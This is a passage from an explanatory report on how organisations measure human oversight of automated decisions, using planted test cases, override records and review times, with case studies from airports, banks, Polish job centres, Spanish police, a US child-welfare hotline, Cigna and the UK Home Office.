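They recommend at least 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups, and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, if a poor score has consequences for the person. The required numbers rose because average hit rates rose towards 100%, which left less difference between screeners to measure. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images.

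Reliability grew with the number of tests as a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, says it should:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original set of tests and r₂ is the reliability of a set k times as long. Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many tests.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at recognising fakes. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners with better scores on the fictional items also caught more of the real ones, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test for each standard deviation in score. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the fictional ones. An airport can use the scores to compare screeners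 or follow a trend, but a 90% score doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. The result comes from a single airport, and an earlier study that the researchers cite found a correlation in one data set but not in another.

Unrealistic images probably explain part of the gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to look for such flaws, they may pay less attention to the bag.

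Seeding also changes the work it measures. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, for example in 2% of images instead of 50%. They look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Airports insert fictional threats partly to counteract this, but in an audit the same effect means that caseworkers may catch more errors during the test than they would without it.

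Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fictional item. They recommend continuing covert tests for this reason, and because X-ray tests don't cover hand searches.

### Planting errors in benefit claims

At the airport's rate, the benefits office would add about 30 seeded cases a month to its 1,000 claims. Even if the caseworkers catch all 30, their true miss rate could be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% upper bound. With a miss rate of p, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. By the same arithmetic as for the re-review, they would have to catch 149 out of 149 to bring the bound below 2%.

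Individual caseworkers see too few seeded cases to be measured reliably. A caseworker who reviews 100 claims a month would see about three, and would need almost three years to reach the roughly 100 tests that the airport needed for even the lowest acceptable reliability. The office can use seeded cases to measure its team as a whole, but it shouldn't discipline anyone over a few misses.

Some of the seeded cases should carry correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who overrides everything would get a perfect score. The incorrect recommendations should resemble the system's real errors, such as a payroll total that includes a leave payment, and should vary in difficulty.

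*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use AI agents, which would count the planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. The benefits office might likewise find that its software's warnings catch an error the caseworkers would have missed.

The most serious objection to seeding is that it could hurt people. If the office planted wrong recommendations on 30 real claims and the caseworkers caught 30% of them, 21 people would receive a wrong decision that the office had deliberately caused. An airport can insert a fictional gun into the image of a real bag because the gun disappears after the test and the bag stays where it is, but a refusal letter affects the claimant as soon as they open it.

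The office should therefore use invented claimants, or old claims with the identifying details changed, and its software should block any payment or letter for these cases. Someone outside the team should keep a list of the seeded cases and confirm at the end of the month that all of them have been removed from the live system. The developers must exclude the seeded cases from accuracy figures and training data. The office also needs a working telephone number for its invented employers, because a careful caseworker will call and a dead number would reveal the test. A hospital could likewise use archived scans and never alter the findings on a current patient's scan.

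Seeding also deceives employees and takes time from real claimants. Thirty seeded cases a month, at 12 minutes each, take six hours of work. The deception is easier to defend if the office tells staff that it uses seeded cases, though not which ones, and goes through the results with them afterwards. The airport's screeners knew that the software was monitoring them. An office that finds even this unacceptable can rely on blind re-review, which uses no planted errors but takes longer to collect enough examples of a rare mistake.

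### What banks do with overrides

Banks have tracked overrides since long before the current interest in AI oversight. A credit-scoring model gives each loan applicant a score, the bank sets a cut-off, and loan officers sometimes decide against the score. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, told banks to report overrides by reason and to monitor how the resulting loans performed. It distinguished overrides based on bank policy, on information the model lacked, and on intuition. It also gave a separate rate for each direction:

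High-side override rate = applicants declined above the cut-off / all applicants above the cut-off

Low-side override rate = applicants approved below the cut-off / all applicants below the cut-off

The benefits office could use the same method. Suppose its system recommends 600 grants and 400 refusals, and that 45 of the 50 overrides turn a refusal into a grant. An auditor who looked only at the overall override rate of 5% would miss that caseworkers override 11% of refusals but less than 1% of grants. Either the system makes few mistakes when it recommends a grant, or caseworkers are not looking for them.

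A bank can track whether applicants it approved despite scores below the cut-off repay their loans. If they default no more often than applicants just above the cut-off, the loan officers probably knew something the model didn't. If those approved on a loan officer's intuition default far more often, the bank has a good reason to stop approving loans that way. The OCC told banks to phase out overrides they couldn't show to be effective. Its examiners also checked whether loan officers made exceptions for some applicants but not for equally qualified applicants from groups protected by anti-discrimination law.

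The supervisors' main worry was too many overrides, which is the opposite of automation bias. According to the 1997 guidance, too many overrides defeat the purpose of having a model. In later joint guidance, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve treated a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a frequent sign that the model needed revision. Neither concern gives a bank much reason to re-examine the cases where everyone agreed with the model.

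The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinded both documents on 17 April 2026, when US bank supervisors issued new joint guidance. That guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but its passage on monitoring doesn't mention overrides. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so more guidance may follow.

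The Basel text is firmer. The version in force since January 2023 requires banks to monitor cases where human judgement has overridden a model's rating, identify who is responsible for approving overrides, and "separately track" the performance of those overrides. It also requires human review of the model's ratings, focusing on errors that stem from the model's known weaknesses. These rules apply to banks that use their own ratings to calculate how much capital they need, and national authorities have to put them into law.

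### Who should be independent of whom

The people who check a decision shouldn't gain from a particular answer. Under the Basel text, someone who doesn't directly benefit from a loan must complete or approve the borrower's rating. The unit that runs the rating system must be independent of the staff who make the loans. Internal audit, or an equally independent function, must review the whole arrangement at least once a year.

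In the benefits office, the second officer in a blind re-review shouldn't report to the first caseworker or have helped with the original decision. The developers can suggest errors to plant, because they know the model's weaknesses, but they shouldn't decide the right answers. The caseworkers' manager shouldn't choose the sample or edit the findings, because it reflects badly on the manager too if the caseworkers catch few errors.

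The auditor shouldn't run the seeding programme every month, because she would be auditing her own work. The Federal Reserve similarly says that internal audit generally shouldn't duplicate the validation of models but should evaluate whether others do it rigorously. A small quality team could prepare the seeded cases, and the auditor could check that they are realistic and that the team counts every miss.

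Separate reporting lines aren't sufficient. The OCC wrote in its 2011 guidance that supervisors should judge independence "by actions and outcomes", and the guidance that replaced it calls for challengers with expertise and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. An independent auditor whose reports nobody acts on doesn't have that standing.

### Reporting the result and testing the repair

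The auditor's report should give the evidence along with its uncertainty. In March, 11 of the 149 re-reviewed acceptances were wrong. Six of these involved a gap between declared and payroll earnings, and in most claims with such a gap the caseworker never opened the payslip. The likely causes are slow software, the ranking by claims closed, and a screen that doesn't show the gap. The report should state who will fix each of these and by when.

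The office also has to fix the wrong decisions. It can correct the 11 wrong acceptances in the sample immediately, but the sample suggests there are about 60 more outside it. The office can use the log to find all 120 accepted claims with an earnings gap and decide those again first.

If the developers add a warning to the screen, the auditor should repeat the re-review after a few months before closing the finding, because the warning's existence doesn't show that it works. If she finds four errors in 149, down from 11, the result is encouraging but weak, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten.

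She will learn more by sampling only accepted claims with an earnings gap, where errors are common. If 20 of 60 such claims were wrong before the change and 8 of 60 are wrong after it, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. She should still check whether the ranking by claims closed changed in the same months, or she may credit the warning with an improvement that came from caseworkers having more time.

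## What have override records shown in real deployments?

Polish job counsellors changed fewer than 1% of their software's recommendations, while child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania rejected about a third of the strongest recommendations they received. These rates alone don't show whether either group oversaw its software well. Override records have been more informative when combined with evidence of which recommendations were wrong, what happened to the people affected, or how long each review took.

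### Job counsellors in Poland

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software combined them with existing records to recommend a profile. About a third of people ended up in the third profile, which in practice offered almost no help. Counsellors could change the profile, but they had to type in a justification, and the software recorded the change.

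Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite early ministry figures showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor profiled about that many, those who made any changes made about three each. About half of the counsellors therefore knew how to overrule the software but rarely did.

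The 0.58% override rate may not reflect automation bias, because counsellors didn't seem to think highly of the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *Poland* attributes the low rate mostly to lack of time, and also to fear of trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS likewise says that people may hold back from overriding a system in case its recommendation turns out to be right.

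According to ministry statistics, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, which left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors skipped some questions.

The log also missed some of the counsellors' own judgement, because they exercised it before the software produced a profile. For example, the form listed 22 obstacles to finding work, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought employers were put off by the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if she thought the problem was hygiene. Some counsellors chose answers to get the profile they wanted. They could then accept it, and the log would count them as agreeing with the software. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska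 (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, conclude that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The 0.58% therefore understates their departures from it, though nobody can tell by how much.

The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and split the rest evenly between the other two. It hadn't tested whether people in each profile needed the help assigned to that profile, so there was no way to tell whether counsellors should have changed 0.58% of profiles or 20%.

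*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on over-reliance has focused on the limits of human thinking and neglected working conditions, which it groups into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish figures support this argument, since better training in questioning an algorithm would have done little to help a counsellor who had five minutes per interview.

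The government decided to scrap the system by December 2019, for reasons that had little to do with overrides. The national audit office had found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Constitutional Court had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the tool used.

### Police officers in Spain

Spanish police officers leave the risk level calculated by the VioGén system unchanged in about 95% of cases. VioGén estimates how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer asks the victim a fixed series of questions, and the software turns the answers into a risk level. The level determines her protection, from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button.

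AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Ten years later, Spanish officials gave about the same figure to The New York Times for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behavior has changed little since the study or people are still repeating its measurement.

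AlgorithmWatch says officers can increase the score by hand. An audit by the consultancy Eticas, excerpted in the AI Incident Database, reports that officers increased the risk in 5% of cases, and in fewer when they felt overworked. If officers only ever raised scores, the 5% leaves out cases where an officer thought the score was too high, and those cases would look the same in the records as cases where the officer agreed with it.

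Eticas concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system with minimal and inconsistent human oversight. The interior ministry replied, as elDiario.es reports, that the audit was based on 31 interviews, while police had carried out more than five million risk evaluations since 2007. Thirty-one interviews can't establish how officers behave across the country, and Eticas itself said its sample wasn't representative. But the ministry had refused to give Eticas access to the database. If officers raised 5% of the scores, the database contains about 250,000 raised scores. The ministry could compare these with later reports of violence to find out whether officers had noticed risks that the software had underestimated.

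Most public outcome data concern the software. According to the ministry, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

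Those 55 deaths are a good reason to examine the system, but they don't show how well it ranks risk. To judge that, we also need to know what share of women receive the lower ratings. If 80% do, women with lower ratings were killed at about a third of the rate of the others, and the ratings are informative. If only 40% do, they were killed at nearly twice the rate of the others. The comparison may also understate how well the software ranks risk, because police give more protection to women with higher ratings, which may have prevented some killings.

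The figures are even less useful for judging the officers' oversight. An investigator would need to know whether the officer in each of the 55 cases had information that should have led her to raise the score. In January 2025, after questions about the system's effectiveness, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, The New York Times, 2025).

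### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that uses public records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts removal from the home reached 18 for any child, the software labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

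Some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it sometimes displayed a score that was too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from corrected data and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their analysis covers 11,802 calls where staff could choose whether to investigate. It excludes, for example, calls about sexual abuse, which the rules required staff to investigate.

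| Calls | Share that staff investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score would carry the label, before the software arrived | 58% |
| Correct score would carry the label, after it arrived | 71% |
| Software displayed the label | 66% |
| Software displayed the label by mistake | 57% |

Staff overrode 34% of the labels they saw and 43% of the mistaken ones, even though they had to ask a supervisor first. So they had some ability to recognise mistaken labels. These figures are better evidence about oversight than any of the Polish or Spanish ones, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

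However, staff's ability to tell mistaken labels from correct ones looks modest. They went along with 57% of the mistaken labels. If a fifth of the labels were mistaken, they also overrode about 32% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of 0.3. Reviewer A, the invented caseworker who caught 45% of the system's errors and rarely overrode it otherwise, had a d′ of 2.4. Many of the errors were small, though. A family whose score should have been 17 rather than 18 may well have needed a visit, so staff who investigated hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

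Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After the visits, social workers opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Staff had apparently found families who needed help and whose risk the software had underestimated.

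There is no equivalent check on the labels staff overrode, because no social worker visited when staff closed a call. Some of these overrides may also have had nothing to do with the quality of the score. Staff investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the software arrived, probably because the county had a limited number of investigators, so they may have had to close some calls they considered serious.

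Among calls whose correct score would carry the label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues infer that staff recognised these calls from other information. If so, it isn't clear why staff investigated only 58% of such calls before they had the software. The calls with the largest errors may have been unusual, or there may have been too few for a precise comparison.

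Even so, the hotline staff resisted wrong advice better than most participants in the laboratory experiments. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Staff had heard the call, and they could look up the original records, which were often right when the software's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well, which matters for any office that introduces AI and then replaces its experienced staff.

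The researchers are less sure about the effect of showing staff only a number. If the screen had listed the inputs, someone might have noticed the zeros, but staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records. The county had fixed the faulty queries by the time the paper appeared.

### Insurance claims in 1.2 seconds

Records of review time led to accusations against Cigna, a US health insurer. Company documents obtained by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

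An algorithm had already selected the claims, and the doctors signed off on the denials in groups. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying it took about ten seconds to submit 50. The 1.2 seconds is therefore best understood as the total sign-off time divided by the 300,000 claims, rather than the time a doctor spent looking at each file.

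A doctor can't read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if the documents are accurate, the doctors didn't examine these claims individually. Review times show this more clearly than an override rate could. A follow-up article, republished by the doctors' campaign group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, 200 times as long. Some of the company's medical directors complained that even four minutes was too short to do the job well.

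The review times don't show that the denials were wrong. If a health plan excludes a test for patients with a particular diagnosis, software can apply that rule correctly every time. Cigna said it had built the system to speed up the approval of some routine claims. To find out how many denials were mistaken, someone would have to review a sample of them again using the patients' files.

Many US states require an insurer's doctors to review the patient's records before denying a claim on medical grounds. Two members of Cigna health plans sued the company in a federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, they alleged that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. If they are right about the rules, a denial could be unlawful even if it was correct.

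### Immigration cases in the UK

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case an official should work on next and what action to consider. The official accepts or rejects each suggestion. During a dispute over a freedom of information request, the Home Office told the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, that it set no targets for accepting or rejecting suggestions and encouraged staff to reject any they considered inappropriate (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024).

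Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025) gives a less reassuring account, based partly on documents the Home Office disclosed. Officials have to justify rejecting a suggestion but not accepting one, which the campaign group calls a nudge towards acceptance. They also have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance. Officials who change their minds are therefore more likely to turn a rejection into an acceptance than the reverse, so a log that keeps only the final answer will overstate how often they agreed with the tool at first.

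The Home Office has no target for rejections, but that doesn't show how many there are. It could count them, but the count would need careful interpretation because an official who accepts a suggestion must still enter the action in a separate casework system before anything happens. Some accepted suggestions may therefore never be acted on, and finding out how many would require linking the two systems. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from the tool's features and rules every year, which can expose a faulty rule but doesn't review officials' decisions.

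The Home Office maintains that IPIC only helps to prioritise work and isn't used to decide on removal or bail, while Privacy International says that its suggestions inform decisions about detention and removal. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description in 2024, but it was deciding only whether the department could withhold parts of some documents. In August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint that raises the data protection question directly and asks the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using the tool.

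The complaint also covers a second tool, which recommends whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Officials can accept or reject that recommendation. But according to Privacy International, the tool also calculates a "harm score" that determines how long the person stays under electronic monitoring. If officials cannot reject the score, a log of overrides will leave out one of the tool's most important effects.

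### When people override most of what they see

Doctors override most of the warnings they get from hospital prescribing software, such as those about a possible drug interaction or a patient's recorded allergy. This may be a sign of alert fatigue, in which people see so many warnings that they stop reading them.

Overriding most warnings can be the right response to software that warns too often. Designers have good reason to include remote risks, since an unnecessary warning takes a few seconds to dismiss and a missed danger can kill a patient. Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 warnings in a month, 60 of them about a serious danger, and doctors override 900. The override rate is 90% whether they heeded all 60 serious warnings and 40 others, or picked 100 warnings to heed at random and so heeded only about six of the serious ones.

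The hospital could find out which is closer to the truth by asking pharmacists to judge a sample of the warnings without knowing what the doctor did. If the doctors overrode the right ones, the hospital should remove some of the unnecessary warnings rather than press doctors to override less, which would lead them to withhold drugs that patients need.

### Finding the errors afterwards

In Allegheny County, the researchers could identify wrong recommendations without planting test cases, because they could recalculate old scores from corrected data. The benefits office could do the same if it stores each input and the model version. Suppose employers later correct the payroll records behind 40 of March's claims, and the corrected figures would have reversed the recommendations. If caseworkers had overridden 12 of these 40 recommendations (30%) and 38 of the other 960 (4%), the office would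 learn that its caseworkers can recognise bad data but miss most of it.

This method finds only errors caused by wrong inputs. It would have missed the error in the part-time worker's claim, because his payroll record was accurate and the system misinterpreted it. To find errors like that, the office depends on appeals, re-reviews and other evidence of what the right decision was.

Later outcomes can provide some of that evidence, but Allegheny County had them mostly for the families it visited. The county could fill part of the gap by investigating a small random sample of the calls staff wanted to close, but visiting families whom staff saw no reason to visit is a serious intrusion. A benefits office can do this more easily because it can recheck a sample of refusals without troubling anyone.

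Review times are much easier to collect, although only very short ones are conclusive. Calculating Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial requires only the number of denials and the total time spent on them, with no medical knowledge.

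## Does being recorded change how people review AI output?

People tend to check automated advice more carefully when they expect to explain their decisions to someone, although the effect has not been consistent across experiments. The design of the record matters too, because reviewers may avoid whichever answer takes longer to enter.

### Answering for accuracy or for speed

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used simulated flights again in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied what the students had to justify. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to justify how fast they responded or how well they followed the moving target did not reduce students' errors.

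An office that ranks its caseworkers by claims closed per day already holds them accountable for speed. It could log every document they open and still get hasty reviews if managers ask only about the ranking.

Wilkins's 2019 master's thesis, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes accountability as being prepared to explain what you did. By that definition, a log makes a caseworker accountable only if she believes someone will read it and question her. The flight students expected to be questioned, so their results don't show that recording alone makes people more careful.

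Two later experiments give some support to the original finding. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an automated aid that was either 80% or 60% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

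Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their own and the partner's scores. However, the combined scores did not differ significantly, so accountability changed how people played without clearly improving the joint result. With eleven measures and only 40 people, some of the differences could be due to chance.

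An earlier experiment with professionals conflicts with these results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation did better, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also answer for their flying every day, so the experiment may have added little to the accountability they already had. Being made accountable might have more effect on a caseworker whose manager has never asked how she reached a decision.

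Who judges the decisions may also matter. According to a 1999 research review that Wilkins summarises, accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know who would judge them. A caseworker who knows that her manager wants fewer appeals can try to please him instead of examining the claim. That is harder if an outside auditor might review any of her decisions.

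Researchers have not yet established how much of the effect comes from monitoring and how much from the prospect of blame. In *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Dharanikota and Ilango (2026) registered a plan in April for experiments that would separate the effects of who bears the blame for an error, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI's output.

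### When correcting the AI takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors, such as a number from the wrong year. Half the participants only had to click to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Accepting a figure took one click for everybody.

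The people who had to type in a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more of the planted errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making their decisions less accurate overall.

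The same effect could still do harm in the benefits office, where 30 of the month's 50 overrides were right. If a longer form deterred one in five of both the right and the wrong overrides, caseworkers would miss six more errors and avoid four mistakes of their own. Accuracy would fall by two claims in 1,000, which managers would probably not notice. But if 45 of the 50 overrides turned a refusal into a grant, as in the auditor's example, most of the six missed errors would leave someone wrongly refused support.

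Asking reviewers for a reason only when they disagree creates a similar imbalance. Privacy International says the Home Office's immigration tool works this way. Beck's experiment suggests that this would discourage overrides but doesn't test it, because typing in a number is different from writing a justification. The researchers ask whether loan officers would reject fewer AI recommendations if rejection required more documentation. Having to write a reason could be a stronger deterrent than having to type in a number, since it takes longer and gives a supervisor something to criticise.

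Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge whether the AI is right and another correct its errors. In the benefits office, a caseworker could flag a doubtful recommendation with one click, and a colleague could decide the claim. This would remove the penalty for disagreeing, but claimants would wait longer, and the colleague might not know why the first caseworker had doubts.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the experiment. The researchers gave half of the participants a chance to win £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth. The sum may have been too small to matter, or people may already have been doing their best. Attitudes towards AI mattered more, and participants who viewed it favourably missed more errors than sceptics did.

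### Asking for reasons on both sides

The obvious remedy is to require a reason for acceptances as well as rejections. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept* with 129 students in a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One group accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click. The other group also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

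| | Click only | Reason for every decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |

The difference for sound suggestions could be due to chance, but the difference for flawed ones was large and appeared for all four kinds of flaw. Based on these averages, requiring reasons raised the students' d′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, from about 0.5 to 1.3. The extra work in Beck's experiment, by contrast, mostly made people object less.

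Fear of blame probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the students took part anonymously and weren't graded. Having to write a reason may have made them think, or just slowed them down. It may also have made them suspect that some of the suggestions were bad, although students who acted on that suspicion without thinking would probably have rejected more of the sound ones too.

Many of the reasons students gave were poor. They justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same words under several suggestions. One suggestion cited an invented theory with fictitious references, but only 14 of the students who rejected it mentioned a factual problem. Others rejected it because it contradicted their argument, which would have been a bad reason to reject a real theory. An office that asks reviewers for reasons might therefore get better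 decisions but learn little from reading the reasons.

The experiment had no group that wrote reasons only for rejections, so it can't show how much better a two-sided form is than a one-sided one. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than most reviewers would see at work. The students also made only eight decisions each, whereas a caseworker might start pasting in stock phrases after several hundred claims.

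Writing reasons takes a modest amount of extra time. Among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of 297 seconds to review the eight suggestions, compared with 121 seconds for those who only clicked. That is about 22 seconds more per decision, or about six hours a month for 1,000 claims.

### Deciding before the AI's answer appears

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the recommendation is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements to make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants decided first and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the AI's advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings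 to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Later results are mixed. Judging first did not help the participants in the heart-sound study. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people judged whether two images showed the same face. Delaying the AI's advice and showing it selectively, for example only on request, reduced over-reliance, but people also ignored correct advice more often. Raees and Papangelis looked more broadly at attempts to influence reliance on AI, including explanations. They found that these attempts increased appropriate reliance in seven studies, reduced it in five and had no clear effect in six.

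Making people rely less on an accurate system can do more harm than good. Over the month at the benefits office, caseworkers switched from a wrong first view to the AI's right answer 160 times, and from a right first view to its wrong answer 50 times. If cognitive forcing made them a tenth less likely to switch in both situations, they would make 16 more mistakes and avoid five. Cognitive forcing would help only if it made them better at choosing when to switch.

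The procedure has other drawbacks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. If a claim takes 12 minutes with a recommendation and 16 without one, asking for a first judgement on all 1,000 claims could add up to 67 hours of work a month. Asking for one on a random tenth of them would add at most about seven. Some caseworkers may enter "grant" immediately just to make the recommendation appear, but this would be visible in the log because they would lock in their view seconds after opening the file.

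### Targets, defensive decisions and surveillance

A measure that helps spot problems can become useless once a manager makes it a target. Suppose the office sets a minimum override rate of 5%, and at the end of the month a caseworker has overridden only one of her 100 recommendations. She can meet the target by overriding four more at random. Only about 7% of the recommendations that caseworkers accept are wrong, so she would probably turn three or four right decisions into wrong ones, while the office's report would show an improvement in oversight.

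A minimum review time is even easier to satisfy, since a caseworker can leave a file open while she does something else. Even the time people actually spend on a case may be a weak predictor of whether they get it right. In Beck's experiment, participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they got it right or wrong, although slower participants did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for other differences between people.

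In at least one case, people adapted to a system that records their disagreement. Some Polish job counsellors chose interview answers that would produce the profile they wanted, so they never had to override the software.

Reviewers may also make defensive decisions, choosing what is easiest to justify over what they think is right. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but that people sometimes decide worse when they try to anticipate what a third party wants. A caseworker, for example, may accept a recommendation she doubts because she can point to the system if it is wrong, whereas she alone would be responsible for wrongly overriding it.

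If she expects three times as much trouble for a mistaken override as for a mistaken acceptance, her threshold for overriding triples. She would need evidence that is 27 times as likely with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, up from the earlier nine times. The office would then lose many justified overrides, even though no one had told her to agree with the AI.

*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that accountability works best when competent people ask about the reasoning behind a decision, and that scrutiny may work less well or make people defensive when it seems punitive or concerned only with outcomes. The pattern was different in a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters, where those who had to answer for their results became more accurate than those who had to answer for their methods. However, forecasters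 eventually learn whether they were right, which a caseworker may never do.

Detailed logs are also a form of workplace surveillance. The timestamps that help an auditor reconstruct a review also show when a caseworker took a break or had a slow afternoon, and a manager could use them in a dispute that has nothing to do with AI. Caseworkers who worry about this may avoid useful work that the software doesn't record. A ten-minute call to an employer looks like inactivity unless the caseworker logs it, and even then it reduces the number of claims she closes.

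### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operators of automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest person may be blamed despite having had little control over the system, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

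An audit log could make this easier. In the part-time worker's record, the code R17 appears beside an acceptance made 41 seconds after the recommendation. No field identifies the person who left the earnings warning off the screen or the manager who ranked staff by speed, so someone reading the record to find out who was responsible would find only R17.

Research partly supports the idea that being recorded changes how people review AI output. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022) concludes that observers such as managers may overestimate how much a user contributed to a result, and so blame people who were right to trust the system. It also concludes that users who feel they contribute little may intervene more than they should.

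In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which AI played a small, moderate or large part. As the AI's part grew, the average responsibility they assigned to the human fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Participants did not simply blame the person closest to the decision, but they knew from the descriptions how much authority that person had. An investigator may have only a log that lists the caseworker as the final decision-maker.

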